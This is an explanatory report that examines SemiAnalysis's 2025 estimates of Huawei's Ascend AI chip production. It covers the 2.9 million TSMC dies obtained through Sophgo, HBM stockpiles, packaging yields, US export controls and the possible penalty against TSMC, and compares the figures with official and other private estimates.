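# SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates of Huawei's Ascend AI chip output and its stock of TSMC-made dies

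## What did SemiAnalysis estimate in April 2025?

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs AI chips called Ascend. They are China's leading alternative to those of Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's AI hardware. Since 2020 the United States has used export controls to keep Huawei from using the best foreign chip factories, and people debating whether those controls work now cite estimates of how many Ascend chips the company can make.

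Two of the best-known estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that covers the chip industry. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published on 16 April, estimated that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, had supplied 2.9 million dies for Ascend chips despite the controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on 8 September, put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 chips. A die is a bare piece of silicon and a chip is the finished product, so the September estimate neither corrects nor confirms the April one. Both articles have a free part and a part for paying subscribers. The free part of the April article gives the totals for dies and memory but not the calculation behind them.

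### How an AI chip is made

A chip factory, or foundry, prints circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and then cuts the wafer into dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the computing. The logic die of Huawei's Ascend 910B has an area of 665.61 mm². *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. Some of the 80 will have defects, and large dies are more likely to have them than small ones because a defect has more area to land on.

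A logic die also needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies. According to a 2026 report on Huawei by the research group Epoch AI, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, typically a slab of silicon that carries only dense copper wiring, and thousands of short connections run between them. Joining these parts into one unit is called packaging. It can fail too, which wastes working dies and memory. The packaging yield is the share of chips that still work afterwards.

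The 910B has one logic die and 64 GB of HBM in four 16 GB stacks. The newer 910C has two logic dies of the same kind and 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks. People in the industry often use "chip" for both the bare die and the finished product, which can throw off estimates by a factor of two, because a million dies would make a million 910Bs but only half a million 910Cs.

### The US controls

Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. That May, the US government extended its export rules to any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for 14% of its 2019 sales. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May and planned to stop shipping to it after 14 September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off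 Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

The next rounds of export controls covered China as a whole. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In October 2023 it tightened the thresholds to cover chips Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first set. It added controls on HBM on 2 December 2024. These controls, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), took effect that day, but companies had until 31 December to comply with parts of them.

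The last measure was the foundry rule of 15 January 2025, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, wrote to stop restricted companies from ordering through intermediaries. According to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), a foundry or packaging company needs a licence to export certain advanced chips unless one of three conditions is met: a designer on an approved or authorised list attests that the chip falls below the performance threshold; the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and verifies its transistor count; or an approved packaging company verifies the count. On the same day the bureau blacklisted Sophgo, the Chinese firm that Huawei had used to buy its TSMC wafers, according to SemiAnalysis.

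### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72

The April article was mainly about CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that they can work as one large computer. It fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and 4 with the switches that connect them. Huawei's own technical paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), appeared two months later. It describes the same layout and confirms that each chip contains two identical compute dies and eight memory stacks, which are the counts used in the calculations below.

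Patel and colleagues compared the machine with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reprinted their figures:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.78 PFLOPS | 0.3 |
| Peak speed of the system | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
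| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |

A PFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, here on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Huawei's 384 chips at 0.78 PFLOPS each come to about 300, and Nvidia's 72 at 2.5 each come to 180. Real workloads will reach some fraction of these peak speeds, depending heavily on software and networking. SemiAnalysis used the "dense" figure for both systems, which excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the calculation and is the fairer comparison. Nvidia advertises 360 PFLOPS for its rack at this precision, which would put it ahead of Huawei's machine, but that figure includes the speedup.

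Huawei's CloudMatrix is faster than the Nvidia rack but uses much more electricity. The text of the April article puts its power draw at 4.1 times the Nvidia rack's, and 2.5 times as much per operation, while the reprinted table gives 3.9 and 2.3.

Patel and colleagues thought that high power use hardly mattered in China. By their account, the country had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has, so a designer there can link many weaker chips with power-hungry optical cables. They concluded that China is instead limited by its supply of chips.

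The design of the CloudMatrix 384 is slightly at odds with this conclusion, though. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip, like each of Huawei's, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so an NVL72 contains 144 logic dies and 576 stacks, while a CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 and 3,072. For each unit of peak speed, Huawei's system needs about 3.2 times as many logic dies as Nvidia's. Huawei can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but this uses up its scarcest input faster, and the number of these systems it can build depends on how many dies and memory stacks it can get.

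### From dies to chips

Patel and colleagues called it a misconception that the 910C is made in China. Huawei designs the chip there, but they wrote that the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs contained dies from TSMC, with memory from South Korea. They wrote that TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs "and 1.05 million Ascend 910C's across 2024 and 2025".

It would be easy to read the two quantities as alternatives, so many of one chip or so many of the other. They are parts of a sum:

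800,000 × 1 die + 1,050,000 × 2 dies = 2,900,000 dies

Huawei could have used all its dies to make either 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. The article's split between the two gives a total of 1.85 million chips.

Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the ban. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.625 million 910Cs, which they rounded to 1.6 million. That many chips would also need 3.2 million logic dies, more than TSMC had supplied, so the figure reflects only the memory stock and is not a forecast of chip output.

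The chips in the die estimate need 11.6 million stacks of memory: 3.2 million for 800,000 910Bs, at four stacks each, and 8.4 million for 1.05 million 910Cs, at eight each. Any other mix of the two chips made from the same number of dies would need the same total, because both use four stacks per logic die. So on the April figures, Huawei had enough memory for all its TSMC dies, plus 1.4 million stacks that could supply another 350,000 dies from a Chinese foundry.

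That margin is small, and it depends on Huawei having the whole stockpile. Epoch AI later assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. That would be enough for only 2.6 million dies, so Huawei would run out of memory before it ran out of TSMC dies.

### Packaging losses

The sum is exactly 2.9 million only if every die ends up in a working chip, but some chips fail during packaging. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and Epoch AI used 80% in its own model. The table below applies each rate to the 2.1 million dies that the April estimate assigns to the 910C, then divides the number of surviving chips by 384 to get the number of CloudMatrix systems they could fill.

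| Packaging yield | Working 910Cs | CloudMatrix 384 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by Patel and colleagues) | 1,050,000 | about 2,730 |
| 80% (Epoch AI) | 840,000 | about 2,190 |
| 75% (CSIS) | about 790,000 | about 2,050 |

At the lowest rate, Huawei loses about 260,000 chips, which contain 525,000 good dies. The 910B's losses may well be smaller because it has only one logic die to attach, but CSIS gave no separate rate for it. Epoch AI applied a rate of 80% to both types, which would reduce the April estimate from 1.85 million chips to 1.48 million.

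The system counts are upper limits, since they leave no 910Cs for spares or other kinds of server. At 559 kW each, 2,730 systems would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of one or two large power stations. That is a small load for a country that has added a US-sized grid in little over a decade, so this rough check supports SemiAnalysis's claim about electricity.

### What kind of number this was

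The April figure was an estimate of how many chips Huawei could make from a stock of dies over two years, not how many it had shipped. The 2.9 million counts a die whether it is in a warehouse, in a working data centre or ruined during packaging. SemiAnalysis published shipment figures only in September, when it also named the stock of TSMC dies the "die bank". The US government's much lower figure for Huawei's 2025 output came in June, so the April article was not a reply to it.

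Other outlets blurred the distinction as soon as they covered the story. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei had acquired enough wafers for over a million 910Cs "from 2023 to 2025". That fairly paraphrases half the estimate, but it omits the 800,000 910Bs and adds a year to the period.

SemiAnalysis also claimed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, would have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2025, with expansion under way in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. At 80 dies per wafer, that would be enough for nearly four million Ascend dies a month, compared with 2.9 million from TSMC over two years.

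SMIC's capacity is a poor guide to its Ascend output because yields are low and SMIC has other customers for the same lines. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 dies on an SMIC wafer were fully functional, and CSIS put SMIC's actual production on the 7-nanometre process, which Ascend dies use, at 20,000 wafers a month. At that yield and volume, SMIC would have to make nothing but Ascend dies for about nine months to match what TSMC had supplied. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, because small mobile phone processors made better business sense while yields on large dies were poor. In the same article, they put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, a little below the April figure, and described the new number as conservative.

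## How strong is the evidence that TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei?

Engineers have opened Ascend chips and found TSMC dies inside, which is strong evidence that the dies reached Huawei. The evidence that TSMC made 2.9 million of them is much weaker. SemiAnalysis has not shown non-subscribers how it arrived at that number, and the main support for it is a lower figure from unnamed officials and a figure close to 2.9 million from an analyst who spoke to Reuters.

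### The Sophgo orders

In a 2026 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. At the time, Huawei was on the US blacklist and Sophgo was not.

TSMC may have broken the rules even if it believed Sophgo, because US controls also required a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, because it was plainly meant for AI and might end up with Huawei (Reuters story in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025).

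The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

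In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to China. In January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo and issued the foundry rule. By then, according to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official had told the New York Times that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

### Who gave a number, and what they could know

CSIS published the lowest figure. In March 2025 it wrote that government officials had told it TSMC made "more than 2 million" logic dies for the 910B, and that Huawei now had all of them. CSIS added "if true". The officials may have seen order records, since TSMC had been answering the authorities' requests for documents for about five months, or they may have been repeating someone else's estimate. Their figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with 2.9 million.

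The 75% packaging yield in the same CSIS report came from industry sources, not the officials, and has no bearing on how many dies TSMC made.

Heim's figure is closer to SemiAnalysis's. He told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. "Chips" must mean dies, since Sophgo ordered dies. Reuters published this on 8 April 2025, eight days before the CloudMatrix article, so Heim did not take the number from that article. But the Reuters story does not explain how he got it. He and SemiAnalysis may have relied on the same people or exchanged estimates before either went public, so it would be a mistake to count their figures as independent measurements.

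In April, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis credited the chart beside their discussion of TSMC to the firm's own data-centre model. Their September article gave the number of dies as "more than 2.9M" and referred readers to the April article for the details, so it added no new evidence on this point.

Many others have since repeated the figure, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Moolenaar's August 2026 letter cites SemiAnalysis for both the number of dies and their cost. His earlier letter, from the House Select Committee on China (2025), mentions nearly three million chips and cites the Reuters story, whose source was Heim. Notebookcheck wrote that the dies were for nearly three million Ascend chips, which would be right only if Huawei had used every die in a 910B. Senator Elizabeth Warren was more careful, writing of "potentially millions" of chips in a July 2026 letter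 published by the Senate Banking Committee.

It therefore seems fairly safe to say that TSMC made at least two million dies for Huawei. The 2.9 million estimate is plausible, but its margin of error is unknown. The difference of 900,000 dies would be enough for up to 450,000 910Cs.

### What the teardowns can show

TechInsights (2025) later did the same work on the newer 910C and announced in August that it had completed its first analyses. In October it disclosed that TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples and that some other parts came from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

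A teardown identifies who made a part, not how many more exist, and it is only weak evidence about the share of 910Cs that contain TSMC dies. Analysts take whatever chips they can get, and they learn little more from five chips in one early batch than from one. Five matching chips picked at random would be quite informative, because if half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies instead, all five would have TSMC dies only about 3% of the time. The same caution applies to what Patel and colleagues had written in April, that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others used TSMC dies.

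TSMC's reply to the October finding is useful evidence about timing. A copy of the Bloomberg story on a Chinese-language forum, titled *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, quotes TSMC as saying that the 910C dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping them. This fits SemiAnalysis's account, in which Huawei built 910Cs in 2025 from a stock of dies it had acquired earlier, but TSMC did not say how many dies were involved.

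### Do the dies fit the money?

Patel and colleagues also wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. If that is right, that amount limits how many dies Huawei could have received.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², which is 106 times the area of a 665.61 mm² die. Rectangular dies don't fit neatly at the edge of a circle, though. A standard approximation for the loss, with wafer diameter *d* and die area *A*, is:

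dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

This matches the CSIS estimate of 80 dies per wafer. At that rate, 2.9 million dies take at least 36,250 wafers, and $500 million for that many works out to about $13,800 per wafer.

Some dies will have defects, so Huawei would have needed more wafers and paid less per wafer. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall at random, so the share of dies with no defects is e^(−AD), where *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. The defect rates below are illustrative, not TSMC's figures.

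| Defects | Dies without defects | Wafers for 2.9 million good dies | Implied price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 36,250 | $13,800 |
| 1 per 20 cm² | 72% | about 50,600 | $9,900 |
| 1 per 10 cm² | 51% | about 70,500 | $7,100 |
| 1 per 5 cm² | 26% | about 137,000 | $3,600 |

TSMC does not publish its price for a 7-nanometre wafer, so the best available comparison is its average revenue per wafer, which is a rough guide. For 2024, TSMC reported revenue of $90.08 billion and shipments of 12.9 million wafers, an average of about $7,000 per wafer. That average covers cheap wafers from old processes and very expensive ones from the newest, and some of the revenue isn't for wafers. A 7-nanometre wafer probably cost more than the average, which would put the price in the upper rows of the table. The bottom row looks implausible. Chip designers often include spare circuits so that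 they can still use a die with a small defect, which would raise the usable share a little.

So the two SemiAnalysis figures are compatible, but that is only weak evidence for 2.9 million dies. Two million dies would also fit $500 million if wafers cost about $14,300 each and the yield was 72%, and only a reliable wafer price could rule that out. SemiAnalysis may also have calculated one figure from the other, which would guarantee that they agree.

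The check does remove one possible objection, that TSMC could hardly have made so many dies for a little-known customer. Even 70,500 wafers is about 0.5% of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2024, and the orders ran over two years.

Some outside evidence supports the $500 million figure. Reuters's sources said that the possible penalty of $1 billion or more came from a rule allowing fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which implies transactions of at least $500 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* also treated the size of the fine as a clue to the volume of chips. However, the possible fine was public before SemiAnalysis gave its figure, and anyone could have got $500 million by halving it.

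### The US case against TSMC

Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which was wrong, or at least premature. Reuters had reported eight days earlier that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a penalty could reach $1 billion or more, but the department had taken no public action. It normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

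Patel and colleagues added that the fine was only twice what TSMC had "profited", but the $500 million was what Huawei paid for the wafers, not TSMC's profit on them. At TSMC's average 2024 operating margin of 45.7%, the profit would have been about $230 million.

Moolenaar made a similar mistake in December 2025, when he praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". His source was the Reuters story, which reported that TSMC might be fined.

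A later case indicates that TSMC had not received a $1 billion fine by early 2026. In February, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) called this the second-highest penalty in BIS history. Seagate, the disk-drive maker, had paid $300 million in 2023, so a $1 billion fine for TSMC would have made Applied Materials' penalty the third-highest.

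The same cases suggest that $1 billion is an upper limit rather than a forecast. BIS (2026) confirmed that Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Seagate and the German engineering company Bosch paid far less relative to the value of their goods. Bosch settled with BIS in June over shipments to Huawei (BIS, 2026).

| Company | Value of shipments | Penalty | Penalty as share of value | Same share of $500 million |
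|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | about $136 million |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | about $250 million |

In August 2026 Moolenaar was still writing that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty". There is no public sign of a charge or settlement since then, so the case appears to be open as of late 2026. If BIS charges TSMC, its letter would probably give the first official value for the transactions and a much better basis for estimating the number of dies.

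TSMC has said little beyond what it has to. In October 2024 it said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was not under investigation, according to DIGITIMES. In April 2025 it repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since that date and said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Its sales to Sophgo do not contradict the claim about Huawei if that claim refers only to direct customers.

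TSMC has said a little more in its filings. It disclosed in its 2024 annual report that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". It repeated that wording in the next year's report and also warned that it might turn out to have broken export rules. It listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding.

### Did TSMC go on supplying Huawei?

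SemiAnalysis has also claimed that Huawei kept getting silicon from TSMC after the Sophgo orders ended. The 2.9 million figure does not depend on that claim.

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues reported a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company, but said they could not verify it. By September they sounded more confident, but about different products. They believed that TSMC was making network switches for Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which Huawei ordered through shell companies, and that TSMC had also made Huawei's data-centre processor on a more advanced 5-nanometre process. They wrote that there was "ample evidence" that Huawei was still using shell companies, but the free part of the article does not include that evidence.

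Switches and processors are not Ascend dies, so getting them from TSMC would not add to the 2.9 million. It could indirectly help Huawei make more Ascends by freeing SMIC capacity. TSMC's statement about the 910C is evidence against continued supply of the Ascend die, but TSMC has an interest in denying it because it could be fined, and the statement doesn't cover the other products.

US politicians have since disagreed about how well the foundry rule is working. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC had followed it since it took effect. But he worried that foundries might conclude that some of their own obligations had lapsed too, because BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a related rule. Warren's letter, as quoted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reporting that this gap "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors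 to reach Beijing". Neither offered evidence that Huawei had obtained more Ascend dies. In November BIS told foundries to stop relying on customers' own specifications when judging a chip's performance, and TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026).

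## How many Ascend chips did Huawei make, and why did the figures differ?

Huawei has never published a count of its Ascend chips. Most private estimates for 2025 range from 700,000 to about 810,000, while the US government told Congress that Huawei could make 200,000 at most. The private estimates are probably closer to the number of chips Huawei finished, but they differ on the mix of chips, and one relies heavily on another.

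### The official figure

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, gave the official figure to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, quotes his assessment that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000".

A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same number for a much broader category, saying China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones (TrendForce, 2025). That number can't be right if it includes phone chips, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones and SMIC makes their processors. Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler at the hearing whether the number was the government's formal projection, and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler said it covered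 only Huawei's Ascends but, in the exchange as Zafar reports it, did not say whether it included chips built from TSMC's dies.

Kessler warned lawmakers not to take too much comfort from the figure, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), written testimony from the following July, did not repeat or revise the figure.

### The private estimates

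In May 2025, the Japanese bank Mizuho forecast more than 700,000 chips, even though it put SMIC's yield at only about 30%, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units of Its Ascend 910 Series*. In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 507,000 chips for 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. They used "production" and "shipped" for the same numbers, so it is unclear whether the figures include finished chips that Huawei had not yet delivered. The 2025 figure was also partly a forecast, because almost four months of the year remained.

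On 30 September, Bloomberg reported Huawei's own plans, citing unnamed sources. Its story, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and it was keeping about 100,000 more for its cloud business and possibly some state projects. The sources put the whole Ascend line at up to one million dies in 2025, including dies in storage. At two dies each, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of those, leaving enough for at most 400,000 single-die 910Bs.

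The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. This is the most useful check on the September estimates because IDC counted after the year ended. But the count has no published breakdown by model and may include Ascend chips outside the 910 series.

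Epoch AI's notes to its chip-sales data say that its figure of 800,000 combines other analysts' estimates of Huawei's volumes, so it is not a further check on them. For the 910C, Epoch AI chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis's estimate was more detailed and Epoch AI trusted the firm's expertise. The notes also give the broker Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs.

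The last column of this table is a calculation from the number of dies in each chip:

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Logic dies in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | not given | not given | up to 200,000 | up to 400,000 |
| Mizuho | not given | not given | over 700,000 | unknown |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Bloomberg's sources | up to 400,000 (implied) | about 300,000 | up to 700,000 (implied) | up to 1 million |
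| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| IDC | not given | not given | 812,000 | unknown |

SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg's sources gave fairly similar totals for Ascend chips, but SemiAnalysis estimated more than twice as many 910Cs, and the chips in its estimate would contain at least 46% more logic dies than Bloomberg's sources allowed for. IDC's count supports a total of around 800,000 but doesn't show how many of those were 910Cs, the more powerful chip.

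### Why was the official figure so low?

No official has explained what the 200,000 covered, so the possible explanations are all inference.

The most plausible explanation is that Kessler counted only chips whose logic dies came from Chinese factories. "Capacity" normally means what factories can make in a year, which would exclude dies already in storage. Epoch AI suggests that the figure may instead cover chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. Taken strictly, that would be too narrow, because China made so little HBM in 2025 that the number of all-Chinese 910Cs would have been close to zero.

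The figure of 200,000 910Cs fits quite well with Huawei using only Chinese-made logic dies. Making that many chips takes 400,000 good dies, or 500,000 if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. At the 16 good dies per wafer that a source gave CSIS, SMIC would need about 2,600 wafers a month to supply 500,000 dies. That is 13% of the 7-nanometre production CSIS attributed to SMIC, which would be consistent with SemiAnalysis's remark that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low share of its capacity.

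TSMC's dies could have made up the difference. If 50,000 of the chips in SemiAnalysis's 2024 estimate were 910Cs, as Epoch AI reports, the chips in its 2024 and 2025 estimates would contain about 2 million logic dies in total. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that TSMC reportedly made. Kessler and SemiAnalysis could therefore both have been right, because their figures measured different things.

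Alternatively, the official figure may have covered only 910Cs. That figure matches the 200,000 that Huawei was offering customers, and Kessler expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. But Kessler referred to Ascend chips in general, and Huawei's planned total for the 910C alone was 300,000.

The assessment may also have been out of date. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei struggled to produce 910Cs for much of 2025 and improved its output over the summer, after Kessler had testified. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of four. Or the government may have been wrong. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

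By December, the White House had considered estimates that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the House Select Committee on China. A tenfold increase in a year is hard to believe, so these estimates probably didn't measure the same thing as Kessler's. The committee's chairman, Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the 910C domestically at scale, "or even at all".

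### SemiAnalysis's September model

SemiAnalysis's estimate depends on two inputs, logic dies and memory, and whichever runs out first sets the limit. For the 910C, the relationship is:

910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

The logic dies came from TSMC and SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out within nine months, by about June 2026, and SMIC to take over. They put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Ascend would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. They wrote that this would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but they must have meant per year, because 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each would yield only 1.6 million dies a month even if every die worked. At a 20% yield, they would give about 3.8 million good dies a year.

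Memory was the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues traced 11.4 million HBM stacks to direct sales by Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and the deadline for full compliance. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. After the controls, the distributors CoAsia and Faraday also supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips. SemiAnalysis exposed this trade and believed it had then stopped, but did not rule out others.

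SemiAnalysis described the 13 million stacks as Huawei's in April but as China's in September, when it wrote that Samsung's Chinese customers had passed their purchases on to Huawei. If other Chinese chip designers kept some of the stacks, Huawei had fewer than 13 million.

Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's figure for SMIC's own 2025 production, which is one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or nearly 1.5 million chips before counting any TSMC dies. A packaging yield of about 80% would reduce that to roughly 1.175 million, but the free part of the article does not give this explanation, and chips made with TSMC dies would still push the total above 1.175 million.

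A second problem is that the SMIC figure implies about 2.5 million logic dies in one year, while 805,000 chips contain only 1.46 million. If SMIC made that many, Huawei would hardly have needed its TSMC stock in 2025, yet Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's output would have been "much lower" without it. Perhaps they meant the figure to cover all the dies available to Huawei, from both foundries. The 805,000 estimate could still be right, because extra logic dies don't raise output when memory is the limit, but the article is poor evidence of how much SMIC contributed.

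### How much HBM was left?

Memory may have been less scarce in 2025 than SemiAnalysis thought. The 805,000 chips it estimated hold about 5.8 million HBM stacks, and making them would have used about 7.3 million if 20% were lost in packaging. That is just over half of the 13 million stacks, yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year.

Epoch AI worked through the balance in September 2026 and found that Huawei still had some left. It counted 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025:

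| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stock in China | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 910Bs, at four each | −1.2 million |
| In 610,000 910Cs, at eight each | −4.9 million |
| Lost in packaging, at an 80% yield | −1.5 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

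That result is sensitive to the assumed 80% share. Each change of ten percentage points in that share adds or removes 130,000 910Cs, and at about 58% Huawei would have had nothing left. A packaging yield of 75% would reduce the 280,000 to about 215,000.

Epoch AI treated the 13 million stacks as a stockpile from the last few months of 2024, so it left out most of the chips Huawei made that year. If the 13 million stacks were instead everything China had bought, those earlier chips used some of them too. Subtracting the stacks used in all of SemiAnalysis's 2024 and 2025 chips, with the same share and yield, leaves about 0.3 million, enough for only about 30,000 910Cs. In that case, SemiAnalysis was nearly right about when the stock would run out.

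Epoch AI then raised its 2026 estimate from 280,000 910Cs to 430,000, assuming that Huawei had used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved some of its stock. It used unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, to estimate how much HBM was smuggled, and called the result highly speculative.

### Did output fall in 2026?

Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more memory. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, though 2 million stacks are enough for only 250,000 and the upper end needs a little more. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited memory.

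CXMT was already processing more than 250,000 wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues calculated that less than half its capacity could yield tens of millions of HBM stacks. But CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues also dismissed the idea that Huawei could use slower kinds of memory, because those would not suit leading language models or large-scale use.

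Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, which Epoch AI thinks is close to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones and laptops. Its bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has faster memory, at 4 TB/s, for the stage in which the model generates its answer.

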